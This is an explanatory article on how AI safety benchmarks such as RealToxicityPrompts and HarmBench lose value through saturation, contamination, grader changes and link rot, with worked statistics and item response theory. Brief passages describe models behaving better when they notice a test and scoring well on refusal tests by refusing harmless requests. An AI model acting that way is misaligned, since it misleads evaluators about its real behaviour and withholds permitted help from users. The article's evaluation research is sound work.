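# How AI safety benchmarks lose their value, and how to preserve and cite them

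## What a safety benchmark consists of and how its parts fail

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to measure harmful behaviour, resistance to misuse or dangerous capability in an AI model. One benchmark might put several hundred harmful requests to a chatbot and count the refusals. Another might ask laboratory questions whose answers would help someone make a biological weapon, and count the correct answers. When developers release a model, they often report its scores in a system card, a document that sets out the model's tests and risks. Regulators are also interested in benchmarks, and *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) names the European Union's AI Act among the laws that are making them a standard tool.

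A benchmark can stop being useful in two ways. Its scores may no longer distinguish between models or no longer measure what its makers intended, or its evaluation artefacts may go missing. Evaluation artefacts are anything a person would need to repeat or check the test: items, labels, code, grader, settings, model outputs and scores.

### The parts of one benchmark

Suppose a reader in December 2026 finds a toxicity score in a paper from a few years earlier and wants to run the same test on a current model. The score comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) released in September 2020. It measures how readily a language model produces toxic text when completing a sentence from the web, given the first half.

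The prompts are the test items. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took sentences from OpenWebText, a public corpus of web pages linked from Reddit. They scored the sentences for toxicity and sampled 25,000 from each of four equal bands of the scale, because a simple random sample would have contained little toxic text. They then split each sentence in half, using the first half as the prompt and keeping the second as a record of how the human writer continued.

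Items can lose their value as models improve, because an item that every model passes adds the same mark to every total and no longer affects the ranking. Items can also appear in a model's training data, either exactly or as close copies, which is called contamination. A model trained on a benchmark's contents, or just on its format, may score higher than it would on unseen data, according to the guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies in ten jurisdictions. RealToxicityPrompts had this problem from the start. Its prompts are halves of sentences from OpenWebText, an open copy of the corpus on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, so some models had probably seen the whole sentences in training. It is hard to guess whether this raises or lowers a toxicity score. A model that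 has memorised a toxic sentence may reproduce it and seem more toxic than it is, while a model trained on the same prompts with polite endings would seem less toxic.

Labels record what the benchmark's makers take to be true of each item. In a multiple-choice test, the label is the right answer. In this benchmark, it is a toxicity score, and the prompts that score 0.5 or more, about 22,000 of the 100,000, count as toxic. Labels may be wrong from the start because of annotation errors, or become wrong later as words change meaning, which San Joaquin and colleagues call semantic drift. Software produced the labels in this benchmark, and a newer version can produce different ones, so two papers that both report results on "the toxic prompts" may have used different prompts. For this reason, *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues,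 2023) provides code for rescoring the prompts.

The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as safe or correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from the developer of the Claude models, compares these options. Code that checks for an exact answer is cheap and repeatable but rejects valid answers in an unexpected form. A model can grade free text, but its scores vary between runs and must be calibrated against human judgement. Human experts set the standard of quality but are slow and expensive. RealToxicityPrompts uses a model as its grader. The model is Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores the toxicity of a text between 0 and 1.

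A grader that runs on someone else's server can change or shut down while researchers still depend on it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jigsaw retrained Perspective without keeping a log of changes or providing version numbers that researchers could hold fixed. Scores from different years therefore come from different models under the same name. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped handling access requests in February, so readers who did not have access by then can no longer get it.

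Besides a grader, the scoring rule needs settings. Gehman and colleagues had a model write 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and computed two figures. Expected maximum toxicity is the score of the worst of the 25, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 reaches 0.5. Both figures depend heavily on the number of continuations. If each continuation of a prompt has an independent 5% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic result is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. With five continuations, it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, for the same model and prompt. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a Stanford suite of benchmarks, ran the test with five. The *RealToxicityPrompts* entry in AIMS, a Stanford database of benchmark results, carries a warning that the two sets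 of scores are not directly comparable.

Code connects these parts by sending the prompts to the model, collecting the continuations, passing them to the grader and calculating the totals. It also depends on other people's software. Gehman and colleagues ran most models with a public library from the company Hugging Face and reached GPT-3 through OpenAI's online interface. Years later, the code may fail to install because it requires a library version that no longer runs on current machines, or it may install but fail at the first call to a remote service that has changed its format. HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* warns users about problems like these and adds that companies may retire the models. A crash is easy to notice, but if the code still runs with a changed default setting in a library, it gives a number that looks fine and isn't comparable with the old one.

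The host is the website or repository that serves the data and code. The 2020 paper gives the address of a project site, and in December 2025 AI2's *Real Toxicity Prompts* site still offered both. Other addresses are less reliable, and *Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2014) gave the standard terms for the two ways they fail. Link rot is when a web address no longer returns anything useful, typically showing a "404 Not Found" message. Content drift is when the address still works but no longer shows what the author cited. Drift often comes from well-meant maintenance. For example, a maintainer who corrects fifty wrong labels and overwrites the old file improves the benchmark but makes earlier scores impossible to check. Journal articles have some protection because specialist archives hold copies and publishers give each article a persistent identifier, a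 permanent name such as a DOI that somebody keeps pointing to the right place. Klein and colleagues observe that project sites, by contrast, often have a limited lifespan and custodians who are not much concerned with keeping them available.

A leaderboard is a public table of models ranked by score. HELM's leaderboards went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. They remain online, but the volunteers who maintain them will add no new evaluations. A leaderboard that is no longer updated looks the same as one that is, so a visitor who doesn't know the date may mistake the top-ranked model for the best current one.

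The remaining part, the paper, is the most durable, but it stays the same when the grader becomes unavailable or someone finds errors in the labels. Readers should learn of these problems through a deprecation, a public notice that a benchmark, or part of it, should no longer be used to evaluate current models. San Joaquin and colleagues want these notices to appear where the benchmark was first published, much as journals publish retractions, but they point out that some benchmarks have no developers left to issue one. Deprecation can leave every file in place, whereas withdrawal means that an owner, host, court or rights holder takes down the benchmark or dataset, or that an owner takes back a recommendation to use it.

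A reader in December 2026 may well get all 100,000 prompts within minutes and still be unable to produce a score comparable to the one in the old paper. A different toxicity classifier would give a score, but the 0.5 threshold and the labels are specific to Perspective, so changing the classifier creates a different test with the same prompts.

### Discrimination, validity and availability

Whether a benchmark is still good depends on three questions that are better asked separately. Does its score still distinguish between models? Does it still measure what it was meant to measure? Can anyone still obtain the test and run it?

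Discrimination can fail through saturation or stagnation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls a benchmark saturated when performance on it is "no longer a useful differentiator" between high-scoring models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two stricter conditions: the best models' scores must be statistically alike, and they must be close to the benchmark's ceiling, inferred from the scores models actually reach. (The paper also turns the closeness of the top scores into a numerical index.) If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated. For example, if five leading models all score between 98% and 99% on a small test, they have probably saturated it. If they all score between 41% and 43%, the test has stagnated, and the cause may be a limit the models share, noise in the test or defective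 items. The difference matters because a new kind of model may outscore the others on a stagnated test, whereas a test at its true ceiling leaves no room for higher scores. Akhtar and colleagues admit that the two are often hard to tell apart, since good estimates of the noise and the ceiling are rare.

"Ceiling" here means the best attainable result, whichever way the scale runs. On RealToxicityPrompts the best result is zero.

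A test has validity, or construct validity, if it measures the concept it claims to measure. Contamination damages validity because a model may have learned the test items rather than the behaviour. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also damage it. If the model behaves better when it notices a test, its score may reflect only how it behaves in tests. A flawed grader can damage validity too. Gehman and colleagues cautioned that toxicity detectors overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority, and gave the phrase "I'm a gay man" as an example. With such a grader, a model can improve its score by never mentioning gay people, without becoming any safer.

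A benchmark is available only if someone repeating the test can get the same items, grader version, and settings.

A benchmark can be available, distinguish between models or measure what its user wants to know, and still fail at the other two. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests that tests whether a model refuses. AIMS's *HarmBench* entry offers the responses of 81 models to 400 items under an open licence, but marks the benchmark as saturated. Those responses come from HELM, which sends each request unmodified and uses its own grader, whereas the original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different grader. Anyone who uses the HELM figures to measure resistance to attack therefore has an available test that neither distinguishes between models nor measures that resistance.

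AIMS marks RealToxicityPrompts as not saturated, based on 42 models from an older HELM leaderboard. The scores still distinguish those models from one another, but they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The benchmark's grader also has known biases and will soon shut down.

A benchmark can also be valid but unavailable to outsiders and unable to distinguish between models. Suppose a government laboratory has experts write 60 questions on handling dangerous pathogens, checks them carefully against real laboratory work, and keeps them secret. The test may measure the knowledge it targets very well, but outsiders can't run it. If the questions are so hard that every current model gets almost none of them right, the test doesn't distinguish between models either. The laboratory has a good reason for secrecy, since the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation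 and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination. But protecting validity through secrecy makes the benchmark less available, and its makers have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

### When a perfect score is the aim

In most of AI, saturation is a nuisance because researchers must write a harder test once all the leading models solve every problem in, for example, a mathematics test. On a test of refusals or toxicity, however, a perfect score is what the developer was trying to achieve. Akhtar and colleagues argue more generally that saturation is not a fault in a valid benchmark, where it may mean that models have mastered the task. It becomes a fault when the test is too small or too shallow to show the weaknesses that remain.

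A saturated safety test can also be used to detect regressions. Anthropic distinguishes capability evaluations, which should start with a low pass rate and show improvement, from regression evaluations, which should stay near 100% and show when something has broken. A capability evaluation can "graduate" to become a regression evaluation. If a developer's last model refused 398 of 400 harmful requests and the new version refuses 371, the drop reveals a serious fault before release, even though the benchmark may have been useless for years for ranking the leading models.

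A model can refuse all 400 requests in the test and still comply with others of the same kind. If it would comply with one in every 134, it still has about a 5% chance of a perfect score, and a popular service receives far more than 400 requests. The calculation also assumes that the 400 are a fair sample of what people will ask, which is probably not true after several years of new tricks for getting around refusals.

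A regression check needs the same grader on every run, or a change in the score may come from the grader rather than the model. The items also have to stay out of training, since a model trained on the test's 400 requests would keep refusing them while its behaviour elsewhere got worse. A model that refuses everything would get full marks on a test made up only of harmful requests. Anthropic advises testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not, which here means adding harmless requests that the model should answer.

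Tests of dangerous capability are different because a high score is a bad sign. When a model does poorly on a set of questions about weapons, its developer can cite the result as evidence that the model lacks that knowledge. Once a model answers nearly all of the questions correctly, the developer can no longer make that argument, and the test cannot show how much more the model knows.

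## Leaderboard statistics: when scores stop separating models

The quickest way to see whether a benchmark still separates the best models is to look at the top of its leaderboard. If the top five models score within a point or two of each other, luck may explain the gaps, in which case the ranking means little. Researchers ran into this problem many times before they had an agreed way to measure it. They released GLUE, a collection of English-language tests, in 2018 and a harder successor, SuperGLUE, in 2019. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites a report that models reached superhuman scores on SuperGLUE within eighteen months.

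Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues surveyed benchmark saturation in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022). Akhtar and colleagues credit them with showing that saturation is common, and that scores on a popular benchmark often rise quickly after release and then flatten. But the survey did not define saturation numerically or analyse its causes. Akhtar and colleagues tried to do both in their study of 60 benchmarks, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

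### The saturation index

The index compares the gap between the first and fifth scores with the amount of luck in those scores. If a model gets a share s of the items right, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the luck) is

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff ), where n_eff = n^0.5

and n is the number of items. Textbook statistics would divide by n itself. Akhtar and colleagues use its square root, which they call the effective size, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full n, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would almost never count as saturated.

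For the top score s₁ and the fifth score s₅, the remaining steps are

SE_Δ = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ

S = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores, measured in standard errors. S, the saturation index, equals 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Saturation is classed as very low (below 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) or very high (0.9 and above). The index uses the fifth model rather than a lower-ranked one because most of the leaderboards list only about five to seven recent, highly capable models.

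Suppose the best model scores 0.98 on a 400-item benchmark, the fifth scores 0.95, and the effective size is 20. The two variance terms are 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, which sum to 0.0671. Dividing by 20 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.058. R is then 0.03 / 0.058, or about 0.52, and S is about 0.76, which is "high" saturation. With the same scores but an effective size of 400, the standard error falls to 0.013, R rises to about 2.3, and S falls to about 0.005, which is "very low" saturation.

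Such cases are common. When Akhtar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the full n, only 18.3% of the benchmarks (11 of 60) stayed in the same bin. When they ignored test size, 23.3% stayed, and when they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% did. They point out that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring bin and that the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. The index is therefore reasonably good for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but much less reliable for counting how many are saturated, because the count depends on where the bin boundaries are set.

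Neither setting is clearly right. In the example, the best model fails 8 items and the fifth fails 20. If the 8 are all among the 20, the models differ on 12 items, and the best model gets all 12 right. Two equally good models would produce a split that uneven about once in 2,000 times. If the failures don't overlap, the split is 20 to 8, and equally good models would produce one at least that uneven about 4% of the time. Either way, anyone with the item-by-item results would conclude that the best model is probably better than the fifth, even though the default index rates the benchmark as highly saturated.

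But using the full n can understate saturation, because choosing the best and fifth-best models exaggerates the difference between them. If a leaderboard lists exactly five equally good models, luck alone will typically put R at about 1.6 with the full n, which makes S about 0.07, or "low" saturation. With the default setting, the same five models on a 400-item test would get an S of about 0.87, which is more sensible.

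Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the choice of items. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, describes an experiment in which changing the prompt format moved GPT-3.5's accuracy by a median of 6.4 points across 53 tasks. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and Akhtar and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that models are much less sensitive to prompt format on saturated benchmarks. Still, the square root is only a rough allowance for this noise. Repeated runs with different prompts would measure it directly.

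The bins also fit poorly with the paper's own test of whether models are statistically alike. That test counts the first and fifth models as alike when the gap is under 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to any S above about 0.02. By this standard, most of the "low" bin fails to separate the top models too. The case studies show the mismatch:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | R | S | Bin |
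|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.11 | 0.99 | Very high |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.92 | Very high |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.51 | 0.77 | High |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.70 | 0.78 | 0.55 | Moderate |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.40 | 1.23 | 0.22 | Low |

Akhtar and colleagues write that Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, "retains strong discriminative power". They are surely right, since the 11.4-point gap would be nearly nine standard errors with the full n. But the default index doesn't support their verdict, because its R of 1.23 is well below 1.96. They also describe the gap on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, as larger than the uncertainty, but an R below 1 means that it is smaller.

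### Saturation and stagnation look the same

The index doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it measures whether the best scores are similar, not whether they are close to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues estimate the ceiling as the highest score so far, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition, whether it scores 99% or 40%.

LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions to keep them out of training data, has the highest S of the five case studies, at 0.99. Its best models score only about 79%, so a better model could still gain twenty points. MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, has nearly the same S, but its top scores are between 98.2% and 99.2%, which leaves almost no room for improvement. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation that ended when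 a new kind of model arrived.

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied the same index to seven benchmarks of writing, such as creative stories. All but one had high saturation, although most of their top scores were well below the maximum. The mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had nearly perfect top scores. Majumdar attributes this difference to some tasks having a real ceiling below 100%. A prompt for a story leaves much more to the reader's taste than a prompt for a proof, which settles what counts as correct, and no model can predict a preference it hasn't been told. In Majumdar's theory, the ceiling is the share of the uncertainty about the desired output that the prompt can resolve.

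This may well be true of writing, but a high index is weak evidence for it. A small test set, a noisy grader or a weakness that all current models share would produce the same bunching of scores. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to estimate the ceiling separately, for instance by measuring how often human experts agree on the same items.

### Sixty benchmarks and six hypotheses

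Akhtar and colleagues started with 61 model cards and technical reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers had released between January 2022 and November 2025. These documents mentioned 190 benchmarks, and a search of highly cited papers added two more. To stay in the sample, a benchmark needed public documentation, a clear scoring procedure, text-only items and a reasonably current leaderboard. Benchmarks from the developers' documents also had to appear in at least five of them. The team then added benchmarks to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests, and ended with 60, between 1 and 114 months old.

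Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, including its age, size, format, languages, top five scores and known defects. A second person reviewed each entry, and the team did a final consistency check. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those reached 0.9. By this reference's definitions, some of the 29 are saturated and others are stagnated.

The sample's example rows list GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 among the best models, so the individual scores are probably out of date for the models of December 2026. Leaderboards may also lack scores for the newest models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, or on MATH-500. The reason may be saturation, cost or marketing. A leaderboard without the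 newest models can only show whether the test separated an earlier generation.

The study then tested six hypotheses about why some benchmarks saturate sooner than others.

| Hypothesis | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No detectable difference |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | Higher rate among English-only tests, which are 16 months older on average |
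| Human-written tests last longer than synthetic or mixed ones | 24 expert, 18 crowdsourced, 13 human and automatic, 5 synthetic | Lower saturation among expert tests of similar age; synthetic tests also low, but recent |
| Closed formats, such as multiple choice, saturate faster than open-ended ones | 28 closed, 31 open | No detectable difference |
| Older and more popular tests saturate faster | All 60 | Small rise with age, not significant; no significant link with citations after allowing for age |
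| Tests built from templates saturate faster | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |

**Private test sets.** Hiding the test items made no detectable difference, the result that has attracted most attention. Akhtar and colleagues say this rejects the first hypothesis, but four private benchmarks are far too few for that. Just over half of the 60 benchmarks were unsaturated, so even if privacy had no effect, there would be about a 7% chance of finding none of the four saturated. Even the most favourable possible result for private tests would therefore have missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. Another copy of the paper counts 52 public and 8 private benchmarks, which is somewhat better but still few.

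The index is also a poor way to judge what privacy achieves, because privacy mainly protects against contamination and the index measures only how far apart the top scores are. If all five leading models had trained on the items, their scores would probably bunch together and S would rise. If only one had, its score might be well above the rest and S would fall, making the contaminated benchmark look better at separating models. The study gives benchmark makers reason to doubt that privacy alone will keep a test separating models for years, but no reason to publish their items.

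**Age.** The mean index was 0.51 for benchmarks up to 24 months old, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for those older than 60 months. The share with an S of 0.7 or more was 42.9% in the youngest group and 54.5% in the oldest. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the trend is not statistically significant, but elsewhere they call age a strong predictor. The oldest group seems to have contained 22 benchmarks, 12 of them saturated. If two of those 12 had not been saturated, the difference between the groups would have almost disappeared. Ulurmak and Kurban call the trend suggestive, which seems fair.

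The sample may also understate the effect of age. The study included only benchmarks with a current leaderboard, and old benchmarks that every model had mastered were less likely to have one.

Nearly half of the benchmarks older than five years in the study by Akhtar and colleagues had an S below 0.7, which fits poorly with the common view that benchmarks wear out quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and it combines many of them into a single index to compare models over longer periods. Part of the difference may come from the definition of saturation, since people often call a test saturated when its top score is high, even if the best models still differ. Ulurmak and Kurban regard it as an open question whether benchmarks are wearing out faster than they used to, because an answer would need dated score histories and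 a definition of usefulness that researchers had fixed in advance.

**Expert-written tests.** The evidence for expert curation is a little better, but it is still only a correlation. Expert-written benchmarks had lower saturation than others of similar age, and some, including ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard (a selection of difficult reasoning tasks), still separated the top models after years of use. The abstract of the conference paper states that expert curation affects resilience to saturation, but the body says only that expert design "may improve robustness". It names age as a possible confounder, because the kinds of benchmark differ significantly in age. Expert items are probably also harder, and difficulty alone could explain the result. Expert authorship doesn't guarantee resilience, since the study classes MATH-500 as expert-written and gives it an S of 0.92.

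Age also confounds the comparison between benchmarks with and without known defects. The 40 with documented problems, such as contamination or wrong answers, were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also older, with an average age of about 51 months compared with 31. Older benchmarks have had more time to saturate, and people have had longer to find their faults. But defects can also cause a plateau by themselves, as in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where some tests reject correct solutions.

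**Test size.** In a regression on all the properties together, age and the number of items had the most consistent association with the index. The model explained about 88% of the variation, but with 60 benchmarks and nine kinds of predictor, a close fit is easy to get and may not hold for new benchmarks. The result for size is partly arithmetic, because the formula for the index includes the number of items. If the top and fifth scores are 0.98 and 0.95, the index is 0.87 on 100 items, 0.76 on 400 and 0.26 on 10,000. Larger tests would therefore tend to have a lower index even if they were otherwise the same.

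The advice Akhtar and colleagues draw from this is still good. They recommend larger tests, which separate models better because the standard error is smaller, a point that doesn't depend on a survey of leaderboards. They also recommend publishing confidence intervals and the spread of the top scores, reporting results for subgroups of items, refreshing the items periodically, and deciding at the design stage when to revise or retire the test.

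### A model of how benchmarks lose information

Leaderboards show that scores bunch together but say little about the mechanism. Esposito and Zhang offer a formal model of it. They write the score of model i as

score = quality + bias + noise / B

where quality is the true ability or safety that the public cannot observe, and bias covers lasting errors such as those from contamination. B is the validity of the benchmark at a given time. (They use "validity" more broadly than this reference does, since it includes discrimination.) When B falls, the noise term grows and the score carries less information about quality.

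B is the sum over all items of each item's weight times φ(θ − c) times (1 − z), where θ is the item's difficulty and c is the capability of the best current models. The variable z measures, from 0 to 1, how far developers or models have already seen the item or tuned themselves to it. The function φ peaks when difficulty equals capability, so items that are far too easy or far too hard for the leading models add almost nothing.

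Suppose a benchmark has three equally weighted items with difficulties 1, 2 and 3, no contamination, and φ(x) = exp(−x²). B is about 1.39 at capability 1, where the easiest item supplies most of it, and again at capability 3, where the hardest item does. At capability 4, B falls to 0.39, with about 95% coming from the hardest item, and the noise is 3.6 times as large as at capability 3. If the hardest item then leaks into the training data, B drops to 0.02 and the benchmark is practically useless, even though the other two items are still clean.

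Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing an item rises more and more steeply with its difficulty, because few people can write questions that the best models fail. Keeping a benchmark useful therefore costs more as models improve. They also assume that a private maker captures only part of a good benchmark's value to society, and so will spend less on it than would be best for everyone.

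The four propositions follow from these assumptions, so they can't serve as evidence for the assumptions. The paper's data on more than a thousand credentialed professionals, from the labour platform micro1, show that scarce expert judgement is paid more. This supports the assumption about costs, but the data don't measure how quickly any benchmark loses information.

On a test scored in percentages, the noise term shrinks near the top of the scale. With 400 items, the ordinary standard error is 2.5 percentage points for a model that scores 50% and 0.7 points for one that scores 98%. Scores on a saturated test bunch together because large differences in quality produce tiny differences in score. The equation works if one first converts scores into units of quality, as item response theory does, because a small error in a score near the top then becomes a large error in the estimate of quality.

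Esposito and Zhang conclude that benchmark makers should protect the items in current use and publish their procedures. This is compatible with the null result on private test sets, because a secret test may stay free of contamination and still become too easy. However, outsiders cannot check secret items. Ulurmak and Kurban suggest a compromise in which benchmark makers keep some items fixed, so that scores remain comparable over time, and regularly replace others that they keep hidden.

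### How far the results apply to safety benchmarks

Only one of the 60 benchmarks, AIR-Bench, is plainly a safety benchmark. It takes its risk categories from government regulations and company policies. TruthfulQA is borderline because a model that repeats falsehoods may do harm, but many people would call it a test of factual accuracy. The selection rules probably explain the shortage, because few safety benchmarks both appear in five developers' documents and have a well-maintained public leaderboard. The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated therefore describes tests of knowledge, reasoning, language and coding, and the rate among safety benchmarks could be much higher or lower.

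The formula applies to any safety score that is an average over a fixed set of items, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses, but it needs changes for other scores. Akhtar and colleagues warn that scores from model graders and pass@k scores, which count a coding problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, need their own estimates of error. Many safety tests use a model grader, check whether any of several attempts produces a given result, or do both. The toxicity probability in RealToxicityPrompts, for example, does both.

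Gaps that look negligible on the index may also matter more on a safety test. If the 400 items in the worked example are harmful requests, the best model complies with 8 and the fifth with 20. An S of 0.76 suggests little difference between them, but the fifth model complies two and a half times as often. That difference could be important for a service that receives millions of requests, and more items or repeated runs would show whether it is real. Developers of safety benchmarks can make such differences easier to assess by publishing the number of failures and the result for each item as well as the percentage.

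The findings about causes are harder to apply to safety benchmarks. Tests of dangerous knowledge are often multiple-choice and resemble the knowledge tests in the sample, so they may stop separating models in a similar way. Refusal tests are different because developers train models specifically to refuse harmful requests, so scores could converge near 100% soon after release. A new method of attack could then spread the scores out again, even if the models haven't changed. Some safety labels also depend on judgement. If reasonable people disagree about the labels on a tenth of the items, a model that matches the official labels 90% of the time may already have reached the highest meaningful score.

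Laws and official guidance that name particular benchmarks are vulnerable to all these problems, because officials often can't update a fixed list as quickly as the benchmarks on it lose their usefulness. In their slides, Akhtar and colleagues call saturated benchmarks with known validity problems the worst case, because high scores on them create false confidence that a question about a model's capabilities is settled.

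## Item-level and behavioural studies: what a safety score still measures

A leaderboard gives each model one number, which doesn't show which items the model failed. Two models may each refuse 380 of 400 harmful requests and fail on entirely different ones. With the result for every item, researchers can work out how much each item contributes, whether several benchmarks measure the same behaviour, and whether a model's answers form a plausible pattern. Their main tool comes from psychometrics, the study of measuring people's abilities and traits with tests.

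### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) treats a test-taker's ability as a hidden quantity, θ, and estimates it from the pattern of passes and failures. Each item has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. In the two-parameter model, the probability that a test-taker passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As ability rises, P follows an S-shaped curve from nearly 0 to nearly 1, passing one half where ability equals difficulty. Discrimination, a, sets the steepness of the curve. For a test-taker one unit above an item's difficulty, P is 62% if a is 0.5 and 95% if a is 3. Software estimates ability, difficulty and discrimination together from the full table of results, usually on a scale where the average ability is 0 and most test-takers lie between −2 and 2.

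The vocabulary comes from exams and can mislead on a refusal test, where "ability" means a tendency to refuse and a "difficult" item is a harmful request that only the strictest models refuse.

The information in an item is the amount it adds to the precision of the ability estimate:

I = a² P(1 − P)

An item's information is largest when P is one half, because the result is then hardest to predict. Suppose a model has ability 2 and two items both have discrimination 1.5. For the item of difficulty 2, P is 0.5 and the information is 2.25 × 0.25, or 0.5625. For the item of difficulty −3, P is about 0.9994 and the information is only 0.00124, so the harder item provides about 450 times as much. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 / √(total information). Ten of the harder items would therefore give a standard error of about 0.42, and it would take about 4,500 of the easier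 items to reach the same precision.

A benchmark that the saturation index rates as highly saturated may still contain a few dozen items that distinguish the leading models. Item response theory (IRT) can find them if someone has kept the item-by-item results.

### Eight benchmarks and at least two kinds of behaviour

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models, the largest study of this kind so far. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. They collected one answer from each model to each of 5,255 items, with sampling randomness set to zero, and scored each answer with the benchmark's prescribed grader. They then dropped items with no valid answers or with the same result for every model, which left 5,067.

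Each model received a separate ability estimate for each benchmark. Factor analysis then looked for a small number of hidden quantities (factors) that could explain the correlations between the eight abilities, using only the 134 models with a valid score on every remaining item. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

| Benchmark | Items | What earns a pass | Grader | Factor |
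|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 296 | Refusing a harmful request | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | 438 | Refusing a harmful request | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | 676 | Refusing a harmful request | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,318 | Answering a harmless request that looks harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
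| TruthfulQA | 817 | Giving a truthful answer | Text-similarity score | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | 802 | Refusing a harmful request | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | 520 | Refusing a harmful request | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | 200 | Handling health requests whose harm depends on context | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the factor names after seeing the groups and caution that they have not validated them. Some of the groupings are odd. Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, is grouped with TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful requests, is grouped under "contextual harm". The grader column shows that all four benchmarks in the refusal group use a language model as grader, both in the contextual-harm group search for set phrases, and the other two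 use other kinds of automatic scorer. The factors may therefore partly reflect the graders rather than the models' behaviour. Rescoring all eight benchmarks with one grader would show how much of the factor structure remains.

The number of factors is also unsettled. One standard measure of fit reaches the usual threshold only with three factors, while another criterion, applied to the individual items, supports two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard "at least two" as the robust conclusion, which is enough to rule out a single safety ability behind all eight scores.

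This matters most when scores are averaged. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that becomes more reluctant to answer anything scores higher on the first two and lower on the third, and an average of the three hides both changes. When the team averaged the three scores as published, 25 well-chosen items reproduced the ranking of models with a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that all three measured strictness, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed average is a cleaner measurement, but it isn't a safety score, because models can raise it by refusing harmless requests.

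### How far a short test can go

Most items carry little information about any one model, so a short test can measure much of what a long one does. In adaptive testing, a program repeatedly gives the model the item that is most informative at its current ability estimate, then updates the estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues selected items using three-quarters of the models and tested them on the rest, over 20 random splits. With about ten adaptively chosen items, they estimated full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than with ten random items. The resulting rankings correlated with the full-benchmark rankings at 0.92 to 0.94.

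The advantage of item response theory (IRT) over random item selection shrinks as tests get longer. With 50 items, random selection recovered the score at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks, so a developer who can run that many may not need IRT.

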